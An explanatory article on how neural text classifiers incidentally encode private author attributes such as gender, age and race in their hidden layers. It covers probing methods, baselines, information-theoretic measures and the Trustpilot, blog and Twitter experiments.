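# Incidental learning of private information by text classifiers

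## Text classifiers, hidden layers and private information

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, a positive or a negative review, or hate speech or ordinary speech. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which first convert the text into a list of numbers and then compute the category from that list. The list may also show that the writer is probably under 35, or that the message mentions a certain doctor, even though nobody trained the classifier to detect either fact and the category does not depend on them. This is called incidental learning of private information. The experiments that founded its study date from 2018 to 2020.

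There are three separate questions about private information: whether it is present in the hidden layers' values, whether someone with realistic means could recover it, and whether the classifier uses it to choose a category. Information can be present in a form that no practical method can extract, and an outsider can sometimes extract a fact that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

### One email through a spam classifier

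Suppose the text $x$ of an email is "Hi Ana, running late at Dr Weiss, can u get the kids? thx". The classifier has to produce a target label $y$, here either "spam" or "not spam".

The program splits the email into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. An encoder then combines these vectors into a single vector for the whole text. The classifier in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) used word vectors of 32 numbers and an LSTM (long short-term memory network) as its encoder. An LSTM processes the words one at a time and updates a running vector at each step. After the last word, here "thx", the running vector is the hidden representation, written $h(x)$. Coavoux and colleagues tried lengths from 8 to 128 numbers for $h(x)$. A small final network turns $h(x)$ into a probability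 for each label. This network never receives the email itself, so anything about Ana or Dr Weiss that affects the label has to pass through $h(x)$.

Many classifiers now use a pretrained model as the encoder. This is a network that has already learned from large amounts of general text, and the developer adapts it to predict the label. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, built hate speech detectors this way from BERT, a popular Google model. BERT keeps one vector per token and updates them all together at each layer. It also adds a special marker to the text, and the final layer, or classification head, takes that marker's vector of 768 numbers as input. BERT is more complex than an LSTM, but the detector is still divided into an encoder and a classifier. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write this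 division as $M = C \circ E$, where the model $M$ is an encoder $E$ followed by a classifier $C$.

Training adjusts the numbers inside both parts until the correct labels come out as probable. With $N$ training texts, and $\theta$ standing for all the adjustable numbers, the procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i; \theta).$$

Now let $s$ be a private attribute, such as the age band of the person who wrote the email. Since $s$ does not appear in this sum, no term in the objective explicitly rewards or penalises $h(x)$ for revealing something about $s$.

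### What counts as private

A private attribute is any fact about a text's author or content that the classifier was not meant to predict. Coavoux and colleagues divide such facts into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit information is stated in the text, like the names Ana and Dr Weiss in the email. Implicit information has to be inferred, as when "u" and "thx" hint at the author's age. The author's gender, home region and identity are usually implicit too.

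Some of the information researchers measure is "private" only in a loose sense. For news articles, Coavoux and colleagues let $s$ record which of five frequently mentioned people an article names. Printing a politician's name in a newspaper doesn't harm anyone's privacy, but these public names stand in for names in personal emails, which researchers can seldom collect and label.

The distinction between explicit and implicit also becomes less clear when there is enough text. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) remark in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* that texts reveal facts about their authors "often inadvertently", and mention the search logs that the internet company AOL released in August 2006. AOL had removed the users' identities, but the queries still contained enough personal detail for outsiders to identify many of the people who had typed them.

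Sociolinguists, who study how language varies across society, have a fairly simple explanation for why writing carries such traits. According to Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, any group that a society recognises will generally develop its own patterns of language over time, if only because its members favour words for the things that matter to them. Linguists call a variety associated with the speaker's background a dialect, and one associated with the situation a register. The narrowest variety is an idiolect, a single person's usage, which makes it possible to recognise an author.

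The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) lists markers of age, region and gender that programs have picked up. Younger writers stretch words ("niiiice"), drop apostrophes ("dont") and use more internet acronyms ("lol"). "Yinz", for the plural "you", points to Pittsburgh. French grammar sometimes states the writer's gender directly, since a man writes "je suis allé" and a woman "je suis allée". Telling a 15-year-old from a 20-year-old is easier than telling a 40-year-old from a 45-year-old, because teenagers are under the most pressure to avoid standard language and working adults have reasons to adopt it. Content matters as well as style. *Age Prediction in Blogs* (2011), by Sara Rosenthal and Kathleen McKeown, found that internet writing habits were important for predicting a blogger's age category, but that the blogger's choice of words was needed too.

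Apart from cases like the French participle, these are averages, and many people do not write like the average member of their group. *Computational Sociolinguistics* describes an online game in which thousands of players guessed the gender of Twitter users from their tweets. The pooled guesses were still wrong for 16% of the users. The same survey describes a widely used collection of blogs in which the known markers of gender stopped working once researchers controlled for the bloggers' occupations. This is a serious problem for linguists, since the markers may never have been about gender. But it does little to protect a blogger's privacy, because an observer can still guess the blogger's gender by way of their job.

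Recent work suggests that ordinary writing reveals a lot about its author. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, converted Reddit comments into vectors and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers often detected gender, country of origin or personality type better than naive guessing, though the results varied a good deal between communities. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, a large language model from Anthropic, a single text and no list of candidates. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public, and gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The result depends on how much of a person's writing is likely to have been in the model's training data. A related model, Opus 5.5, did not identify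 the writer of any of 91 stories by unknown authors.

A spam classifier computes its hidden representation from the email's text alone, so an observer can learn no more about the author from the representation than from the email itself, and may learn far less. Measuring how much less requires experiments.

### Information the label needs and information it does not

Coavoux and colleagues draw the basic distinction in this subject, between private information that correlates with the target label and private information that does not. Either kind can be explicit or implicit. They expect a network to learn the first kind because it helps predict the label, so hiding it may reduce accuracy. The second kind doesn't help with the task, but a network might still learn it "incidentally", as they put it, and an observer could exploit it just the same.

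Li and colleagues describe how a classifier that judges whether sentences are positive or negative might learn private information that helps it predict the label. If the training data contain many sentences by one habitually gloomy person, recognising that person is a good way to predict "negative". A powerful network might learn to detect the author and ignore the meaning of the sentence. The author's identity is useful at least until the classifier is applied to sentences by people who were not in the training data.

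Coavoux and colleagues say that correlated information "will be learned", which is a little too strong. Suppose women give slightly higher ratings than men in some set of reviews. If a review contains "never again, awful service", its rating is already clear, and knowing the writer's gender adds almost nothing. Training favours keeping a correlated attribute only to the extent that it improves predictions beyond what the rest of the text allows.

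Whether an attribute is relevant also depends on the label and the dataset. Author age may be useless for sorting news by topic but quite useful for sorting blog posts, where teenagers write about school. Relevance is also a matter of degree. Song and Shmatikov coined the term "overlearning" for a model that learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside its objective, meaning attributes that are neither finer or coarser versions of the label nor statistically correlated with it. They checked for correlation using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation). It was 0.033 between the score of a Yelp review and the identity of its author, which is small but not zero.

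Coavoux and colleagues illustrate the privacy risk with a spam detection service. The provider receives only vector representations of a user's emails, never the emails themselves, and returns a verdict on each. Those vectors should not let the provider identify the user's contacts and correspondents or build a profile of the user. Coavoux and colleagues describe this service as a potential application. They tested their methods on the sentiment of customer reviews and the topics of news articles and blog posts, not on emails.

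A good spam classifier might also need some of the information that the user wants to hide. The name of Ana's doctor probably has nothing to do with whether a message is spam, but a message that mentions somebody the recipient writes to every week is more likely to be genuine, so the user's contacts might be useful to the classifier. Whether it needs them depends on the filter, and a designer who wanted to protect them would have to find out.

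### Who could see a hidden representation

The privacy question arises when someone receives the vector $h(x)$ without the email, since anyone who already has the email doesn't need the vector. People can receive the vector alone in several ways.

The main setting in the early papers is model partitioning, in which the user's phone runs the first part of the network and sends the resulting vector to a server, which runs the rest. Song and Shmatikov write that partitioning spreads the computing load and is supposed to protect the input, since the raw text stays on the phone. Li and colleagues also consider a third party that handles sensitive emails for grammar correction or translation.

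The same design, now usually called split inference, has returned with large language models, which are too big to run entirely on a phone. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the current version. The phone computes the first few layers and sends only the intermediate values to the server, which computes the many remaining layers. A server that knew the phone's share of the model could search for an input that would produce the same values, and in the paper's tests it recovered users' prompts almost word for word. This setup leaks more than a text classifier whose phone part runs all the way to $h(x)$, because the server here receives a separate vector for every token, taken from early in the network. Even so, the result shows that converting text to numbers does not by itself make it private.

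Chatbot systems also store vectors of past conversations in databases as a form of memory, and Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, count these databases among the places where personal data can escape. A company might delete its users' messages on schedule but keep the vectors for years, believing them harmless. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) gives some idea of what stored vectors can reveal. It examines the running summary that some language models update as they process text, which is similar to the LSTM's running vector. An observer who received only values from that summary, without the text or author names, estimated authors' ages with an average error of 6.56 years, against 11.30 years for always guessing the median. The estimate beat the median guess for 216 of 300 authors. The authors were synthetic profiles, not real people, so the figures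 are better evidence that the summary can contain information about age than of how accurate the method would be on actual users.

The third route is sharing features between tasks. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) explain in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* that in multitask learning, one encoder serves many tasks and each task adds its own small output layer. An email company could compute $h(x)$ once and pass it to a spam team, an advertising team and an outside contractor. Each could then train a further classifier on the vectors for a purpose that the users never heard of. Researchers test for leakage in much the same way, by training a second classifier, called a probe, to predict $s$ from $h(x)$.

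In all these cases, the encoder's makers did not intend to expose anyone. A model deliberately built to leak private facts through its vectors is a different problem, even if the observer does the same thing.

### New inputs and training records

The better-known privacy worry about neural networks is that they may reveal information about their training data. For example, a language model may repeat a phone number from its training text. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) notes that merely learning that someone's record was in a medical data set may reveal a diagnosis. Membership reveals nothing when the data cover everybody, as in a national census.

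In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as the average effect of including a record in the training set on a score that measures how strongly the model's behaviour suggests it trained on that record. If $Y(1)$ is the score when the record was in the training set and $Y(0)$ is the score when it was not, memorisation is $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. This definition does not cover the email to Ana, because the classifier had finished training before anybody wrote it, but the email's vector may still reveal the writer's age. Coavoux and colleagues explicitly aim to protect unseen texts that a user supplies, rather than training examples.

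The two problems call for different protections. Differential privacy, the standard formal safeguard in training, limits how much any single training record can change the finished model. It does not protect messages the model processes after training. Most research has also focused on other problems. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with exposure of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered three categories, including the one closest to incidental learning, inferring personal attributes from innocuous text.

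Song and Shmatikov tried to identify which of 137 Yelp users had written a review. The classifier had not trained on the reviews under attack, but it had trained on other reviews from the same group of users. Success in such a test may be partly due to that earlier training, and would not automatically carry over to people whose reviews were not in the training data.

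## How recovery from a hidden layer is measured

Researchers measure leakage by counting how often a probe correctly predicts a private attribute for new texts. The probe is easy to train, but its accuracy is harder to interpret, because a probe can score 75% on vectors that contain no information about the attribute and 50% on vectors that contain a good deal.

### The protocol step by step

Coavoux and colleagues describe the procedure in three phases, which break down into five steps:

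1. Train the classifier on pairs $(x, y)$ in the ordinary way, without using $s$.
2. Freeze the classifier, so that nothing done later can change its encoder.
3. Take texts with a known private attribute, run them through the encoder, and store the pairs $(h(x), s)$.
4. Train a probe on these pairs.
5. Run new texts through the same encoder and compare the probe's predictions with the true values of $s$.

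Freezing the encoder matters because it would otherwise learn to detect $s$ during step 4. A high score would then show only that someone can build a detector for $s$.

The probe outputs a probability $q_\phi(s \mid h(x))$ for each value of the attribute, where $\phi$ stands for the probe's own adjustable numbers. With $M$ pairs, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log q_\phi(s_i \mid h(x_i)).$$

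The probe's loss is the classifier's loss with $s$ in place of $y$ and $h(x)$ in place of the text. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h(x)$ and turns the sum into a probability. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers of its own, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Coavoux and colleagues used an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units.

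They trained the probe on the same texts as the classifier, but they point out that an attacker who can run the encoder could use any texts labelled with the attribute. The protocol requires either access to the encoder or a supply of vectors already labelled with the attribute, so an attacker who steals only unlabelled vectors cannot carry out step 4.

The "new texts" in step 5 can come from people who are already in the training data or from people who are not. If they come from the same people, a probe may learn to recognise Ana's writing, associate it with "woman", and classify her next email correctly without having learned anything general about gender. This is a realistic threat if the observer already has labelled emails from Ana, but a misleading result otherwise. Recent studies often guard against it. For example, in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) probed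 a model that summarises hospital records, and kept each patient's records entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

### Comparisons for the score

The first comparison is between the probe's accuracy and the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Coavoux and colleagues' best probe for the gender of German reviewers was right 75.2% of the time, but always guessing the more common gender also scores 75.2%, so this accuracy alone is not evidence of leakage.

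The accuracy of a model trained directly on $s$, with an encoder free to adapt to it, roughly indicates how much the texts reveal about $s$. In the German case this model also scored 75.2%. Nothing in the experiment could extract gender from those reviews, so the probe's failure is little evidence about the sentiment classifier. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call the directly trained model's accuracy an upper bound, but their own results exceed it. Their direct model predicted a two-valued race label correctly for 83.9% of tweets. A probe on DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, reached 84.7%. The direct model was trained on only 166,000 tweets, and DeepMoji's vectors were evidently a better starting point than the raw words.

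When data are scarce, the directly trained reference model can fall much further short of what a probe recovers. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained BERT directly to identify 25 Reddit users from fewer than 1,000 comments. It scored 19.0%, about three points above its majority baseline. A simple linear probe on vectors from their hate speech detector scored 39.8%, against a majority baseline of 8.2%. The two scores can't be compared exactly because the baselines differ, but the direct model's score was clearly not an upper limit on recovery.

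Running the same probe on an encoder that was never trained on the target label shows how much that training contributed, which is sometimes very little. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the first layer of ELMo, an early pretrained model, and it scored 97.2%. When they replaced the trained layers with an LSTM with random weights, the probe still scored 96.3%, because random mixing leaves much of the input recoverable.

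For a classifier built on a pretrained model, the natural baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. Without that baseline, the entire leak could be wrongly attributed to fine-tuning. Meisenbacher and colleagues' probe identified the 25 Reddit users slightly better before BERT was fine-tuned on hate speech (40.7%) than afterwards (39.8%). On Twitter, with ten users, the score rose from 84.0% to 88.2% after fine-tuning.

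Another check is to predict the attribute directly from the text, without the encoder. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed language models for whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and compared the probes with classifiers that used only short word and character sequences, or 14 simple statistics such as text length and punctuation. If these classifiers do as well as the probe, the attribute is detectable from surface features of the text, and the encoder may have done no more than preserve those features.

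### Balancing the label and the attribute

The majority baseline fails when the private attribute correlates with the target label. Suppose half of a set of reviews are positive, and men wrote 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. Men wrote half of the reviews overall, so the majority baseline is 50%. But $h(x)$ exists to predict sentiment. A probe can extract the sentiment, answer "man" for every positive review and "woman" for every negative one, and be right 80% of the time, even if the vector contains nothing else about gender. In general, the best guess from the label alone has accuracy

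$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_s P(s \mid y) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

In practice the vector reflects the classifier's predicted sentiment, which is sometimes wrong. If the classifier is right about 90% of reviews, and its errors are independent of gender, the trick yields $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$.

Elazar and Goldberg deliberately built skewed data sets of this kind. They trained the classifier on the skewed data, but trained and tested the probe on balanced data, in which each label had equal numbers of both groups. A probe that used only the label would then be 50% accurate, so any higher accuracy has to come from other information in the vector. Balancing only the probe's data matters because skewed training data may lead the encoder to detect gender, and balancing the classifier's data as well would hide that effect.

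A researcher who has too few texts to balance can instead compare the probe with the guess from $y$. If that guess is right 80% of the time, a probe score of 83% counts as three points of leakage, rather than the 33 points measured from a 50% baseline. The right figure depends on the observer. The three-point figure applies to a server that returns the label, because it already has that information. The 33-point figure applies to an outsider who was never supposed to learn the label.

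### From a percentage to bits

In Elazar and Goldberg's test of a sentiment classifier for tweets, with the race label as the private attribute and balanced data, the probe scored 64.5% and the directly trained model scored 83.9%. Chance was 50%, so the probe's gain over chance was 14.5 points, about 43% of the directly trained model's gain of 33.9 points.

Information theory offers a second scale. The entropy $H(s)$ measures uncertainty about $s$ in bits, and equals 1 bit for an attribute with two equally common values. The mutual information $I(s; h)$ is the average amount by which the vector reduces that uncertainty:

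$$I(s; h) = H(s) - H(s \mid h).$$

Fano's inequality links this quantity to error rates. For a two-valued attribute, a predictor with error rate $e$ can exist only if the remaining uncertainty $H(s \mid h)$ is at most

$$H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The probe's error rate was 0.355, and $H(0.355)$ is about 0.94, so the vector holds at least $1 - 0.94$, or about 0.06 bit, of a 1-bit attribute. The same calculation for the directly trained model, with an error rate of 0.161, gives at least 0.36 bit. Measured in bits, the probe recovered roughly a sixth of what direct training did, compared with 43% when measured by the margin over chance. The ratios differ because the number of bits grows with the square of the margin near chance. Both are correct, but the choice between them can make the same leak look large or small.

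The mutual information can be higher than this bound because the same accuracy can arise in different ways. A probe would reach 64.5% if it were slightly better than a coin toss on every tweet. It would also reach 64.5% if the vectors determined the answer for 29% of tweets and carried no information about the rest, since $0.29 + 0.71 \times 0.5 = 0.645$. In the second case the mutual information would be 0.29 bit, nearly five times the bound, and the privacy problem would be quite different because a minority of writers would be fully exposed and everyone else would be safe.

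Accuracy discards this difference, but the probe's probabilities preserve it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use a bound based on them:

$$I(s; h) \geq H(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q_\phi(s \mid h)\right].$$

The last term is the probe's average loss on test texts, in bits. The bound tightens as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones. An average loss of 0.8 bit on a balanced two-valued attribute would prove that the vector holds at least 0.2 bit of information about the attribute, whatever the probe's accuracy.

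Even 0.06 bit can matter, because an observer may have many vectors from one person. If a probe is right 64.5% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 messages is right about 93% of the time. The true gain would be smaller because real errors are not independent. The probe will repeatedly misclassify someone who writes unlike the rest of their group.

### Mutual information and usable information

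Mutual information shows whether private information is present, but not how hard it is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

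Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that a given observer is able to use. In the notation of this subject,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](s)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to s) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(s) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid h).$$

The first expression is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when given the vector, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(s)$ is the lowest average loss without the vector. The difference is the usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

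*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain much more information than a probe can use if it encodes that information in a highly nonlinear way. For example, suppose two numbers in $h(x)$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the author is over 35 exactly when the two have the same sign. The vector then holds the full bit about age, but the linear probe with the lowest loss assigns every text a probability of 50% because neither number is informative by itself. The usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for an MLP.

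Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with computation, as it does in decryption. The vector can never have more mutual information with the author's age than the email has, but an encoder may turn scattered hints about age into something that a simple probe can detect. An observer with modest tools may then predict age better from the vector than from the email. The DeepMoji result looks like an example of this.

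Usable information also has practical advantages over mutual information. Coavoux and colleagues considered mutual information but found it hard to compute for continuous vectors. And since hidden states can in principle preserve the whole input, mutual information may be high for nearly any attribute. Researchers can estimate usable information from samples, and every probing experiment already does so for the family its probe belongs to. The result holds only for that family, however. Xu and colleagues trained representations of personal records to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then attacked them with other types. The protection usually held against the type used in training and failed against the others.

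### Control tasks and the strength of the probe

Hewitt and Liang questioned whether the strongest available probe is the best choice, even if stronger probes recover more. A powerful probe with plenty of training data could learn the task itself, using the representation only to identify the input. A high score would then come from the probe's own learning.

Their remedy is the control task. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. No representation can contain these tags in advance, and the only way to predict them is to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

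| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, size chosen for selectivity | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's accuracy rose by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 points on the meaningless one, so it is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

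The method has to change for private attributes, where a probe receives one vector for a whole text. The random labels must follow something that training and test texts share, because if each text had its own random label, nothing learned from one text would help with the next. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to do this for hidden states from different positions in a language model's reasoning, where position alone partly predicted the outcome. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.

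One control assigns each author a label by coin toss and uses it for all of that author's texts. A probe's score on these labels shows how well it can do by recognising individuals. If it scores 70% on gender and 68% on the coin tosses, the gender score comes mostly from recognising authors. Another control shuffles the values of $s$ among texts with the same $y$. This preserves only the link between label and attribute, so the score on shuffled data is another estimate of how well $s$ can be predicted from the label alone.

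Control tasks are still standard advice, recommended in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, but they have had critics from the start. Pimentel and colleagues argue that memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that a researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should always use the most accurate probe because it gives the tightest bound. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control task gave a misleading result. The paper's new probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the other experiments suggested it was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the attribute's values to someone who already has the vectors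 instead. This total includes the bits needed for the probe itself, so a probe that has to learn a great deal on its own scores worse.

A linguist uses a probe to find out whether the encoder has organised its vectors by part of speech, so the result is misleading if the probe learns to do the organising itself. An attacker only needs to recover the information, whether the encoder or the probe organised it. If a large MLP can recover the ages of people it has never encountered, their ages have leaked, however unselective the MLP is. For privacy, then, Pimentel and colleagues' advice seems right, as long as the test texts come from the people whose privacy is at stake. Control tasks are still useful for working out why a probe succeeded and whether it would succeed on strangers.

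### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

If a probe clearly beats the right baseline, the hidden layer contains the information. A probe that performs at chance is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple, badly trained or short of data. Coavoux and colleagues acknowledge that one unsuccessful attacker is not enough to call a representation safe, though they tried only one type of attacker.

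Elazar and Goldberg found that even probes of the same type can give different results. They trained an encoder to prevent a classifier, trained alongside it, from predicting the race label. That classifier ended at 49.0% accuracy, which suggested that no information about race was left. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data, and it scored 56.0%. The first classifier had to adapt to an encoder that changed at every step, while the new probe was trained on a fixed one.

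A researcher can also miss a leak by probing the wrong vector. Liu and colleagues trained their summarising model to make patients' recorded race hard to recover from one vector, the hidden state of the prompt's last token. With five equally common categories, chance was 20%. A linear probe on that vector scored 20.3% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 21.9%), so a leak of a point or two remains possible. Linear probes on the average of all the prompt's token vectors, from the same model, still scored about 32%. MLPs scored between 27% and 33% on such averages, so the more flexible probe did not reliably do better. In theory, enlarging the family of probes cannot raise the best possible loss, but training doesn't always find the best predictor, so it makes sense to try several probes and report the most successful.

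### Recovery and use

If $h(x)$ contained nothing about race, the label could not depend on race. But $h(x)$ can contain information that the final layers don't use, so finding race there doesn't show that the label depends on it. Elazar and Goldberg therefore go further than probing allows in concluding that text classifiers "likely condition on" demographic attributes when making decisions.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can recover information a classifier does not need for its task. They trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help to predict the label. A probe could still tell past from present in that classifier's vectors 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a classifier trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Similarly,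 Laubrock found that probes of language models could separate AI-written from human-written texts, but when asked directly, the models did not use this information and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

To find out whether a classifier uses an author's gender, a researcher has to alter the gender information in $h(x)$ and check whether the predicted label changes. An observer who only wants to learn the author's gender does not need to run this test.

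## Experiments on author gender, age and race

Two 2018 papers, one by Coavoux and colleagues and the other by Elazar and Goldberg, tested how well a probe could recover an author's demographic traits from a text classifier's hidden representation. The texts were customer reviews, blog posts and tweets. The probes usually beat guessing, often by 5 to 15 points, but the results for gender differed greatly between the two papers. A 2019 follow-up co-written by Elazar found that the probes for gender and age mostly failed on texts from other sources.

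### Customer reviews and blog posts

Coavoux and colleagues took their reviews from Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies. They kept only reviews by people who had stated their birth year and gender, and trained separate classifiers for Denmark, France, Germany, the UK and the US. Each classifier was an LSTM that predicted a review's score on a five-point scale from its text. The French classifier was trained on 9,136 reviews and the Danish one on 82,193. The private attributes were the reviewer's gender and age band, either under 35 or over 45. Leaving out people aged 35 to 45 makes the age bands easier to tell apart.

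The blog classifier predicted a post's topic. The posts had no topic labels, so the researchers used an automatic method that describes each post as a mixture of ten topics, and kept only the posts in which one topic made up more than 80%. They also selected blog posts so that the two genders and the two age bands (under 20 and over 30) were about equally common, which they did not do for the reviews.

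They tried encoders of five sizes for each source and reported the most successful probe. The table compares its accuracy with the majority baseline and with a model trained directly on the attribute. All figures are percentages.

| Source | Gender: majority | Gender: probe | Gender: direct | Age: majority | Age: probe | Age: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Denmark | 61.6 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
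| Reviews, France | 61.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| Reviews, Germany | 75.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 75.2 |
| Reviews, UK | 58.8 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 76.3 |
| Reviews, US | 63.5 | 64.7 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 74.8 |
| Blog posts | 50.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

Age leaked in four of the five countries. The leak was clearest in France, where the probe beat the baseline by 10.5 points. That is about 120 more correct answers on a test set of 1,141 reviews, far more than chance would produce. In Denmark and the UK the probe gained about 5 points, roughly a quarter of what direct training gained. In the US it gained only 0.2 points, although direct training gained 11, so American reviews contained signs of age that the probe could not recover from the sentiment classifier's vectors.

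The probe's accuracy on gender stayed at or near the baseline in all five countries. The largest gain was 1.2 points, in the US, and gains that small could easily be chance, particularly when each is the best result from five encoders. Training directly on gender beat the baseline by 8 to 11 points outside Germany, so the reviews did contain information about gender. Most of that information was missing from the sentiment classifier's vectors, or at least the probe couldn't use it to predict gender correctly.

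The second possibility is plausible because one gender wrote most of the reviews. In Germany the more common gender wrote 75.2% of the test reviews, so a probe should guess the other gender only when the evidence in the vector favours it by more than three to one. Evidence of two to one for the other gender would lower the probability of the more common one from 75% to 60%. That is a loss of privacy, but the probe's guess and accuracy would not change. The blog data don't have this problem because the genders were balanced, and the probe recovered gender from them almost as well as direct training did. Balancing may explain part of the difference between blogs and reviews, though blog posts are probably also more personal than reviews of companies.

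The target label, the review score, may also complicate the results. Coavoux and colleagues did not balance the age bands within each score, so a probe could extract the score from the vector and use it to guess the age. This is unlikely to fully explain the French result. About 69% of French test reviews had the most common score. For the score alone to identify the age band 60.6% of the time, one age band would have to have written roughly 58% of the reviews with that score and only 33% of the rest. The French classifier also predicted scores poorly, with 72.7% accuracy, so its vectors were an unreliable guide to the score.

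This objection applies more strongly to the blog results. The blog classifier was trained to predict topic, and teenagers and adults write about different things. Some of the 13.9-point gain for gender and the 5.5-point gain for age may come from topic information that the classifier was supposed to extract.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Trustpilot reviews in the same year, using a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns of words) instead of an LSTM. They detected age, gender and location with results well above the majority baseline, though age and gender were less clear than location. Their gender result doesn't match the near-zero gains in the table. The two studies used different encoders and selected reviews differently, and neither paper isolates the cause.

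Coavoux and colleagues measure privacy by averaging the probe's accuracy on gender and age. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (2020), which rebuilt the experiment with BERT as the encoder, uses the same average. This average can hide differences between the two attributes. For the French reviews, it indicates a moderate leak of demographic information, although the leak of age was substantial and there was no measurable leak of gender.

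### Tweets with the label and the attribute balanced

Elazar and Goldberg were concerned that automated systems for credit, insurance and hiring decisions might indirectly take account of race or gender when processing an applicant's writing. They knew of no suitable public data on such decisions, so they chose two harmless tasks on Twitter and argued that if demographic traits leaked there, they would probably leak in more sensitive tasks too.

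The researchers could create the labels for both tasks automatically. For sentiment, they collected tweets containing emojis from either a positive or a negative list, labeled each tweet by its emojis, and then deleted the emojis. For mention prediction, they removed all usernames, and the classifier had to decide whether a tweet had originally addressed or named another user, which amounts to separating conversation from announcements.

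The tweets with race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, from which the researchers took 166,000 tweets for training. The tweets with gender and age labels came from PAN16, a data set of 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Its compilers looked up each user's LinkedIn profile, judged gender from the name and photograph, and worked out age from a birth date or the year the person started a degree. The age bands were 18 to 34, and 35 or over.

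In their main experiment, Elazar and Goldberg balanced each split of the data for both the label and the attribute, so a probe that learned nothing about the attribute would score 50%. This removes both difficulties with the Trustpilot results. They also tried skewed data and found more leakage.

| Attribute | Direct training | Probe on sentiment classifier | Probe on mention classifier | Probe on DeepMoji |
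|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 84.7% |
| Gender | 67.7% | not tested | 60.1% | 67.2% |
| Age | 64.8% | not tested | 59.4% | 67.1% |

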